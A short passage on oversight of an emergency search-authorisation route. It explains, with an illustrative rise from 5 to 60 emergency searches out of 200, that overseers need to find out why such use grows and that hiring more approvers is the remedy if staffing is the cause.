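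The emergency route could also become the normal one because it is quicker. If a service used it for five of 200 searches in January and 60 of 200 in June, the overseer should find out why. The threats may have become more urgent, or the ordinary route may have too few staff. If the problem is staffing, the service should hire more approvers and reviewers, because calling routine work an emergency would leave the overseer less time to examine real emergencies.
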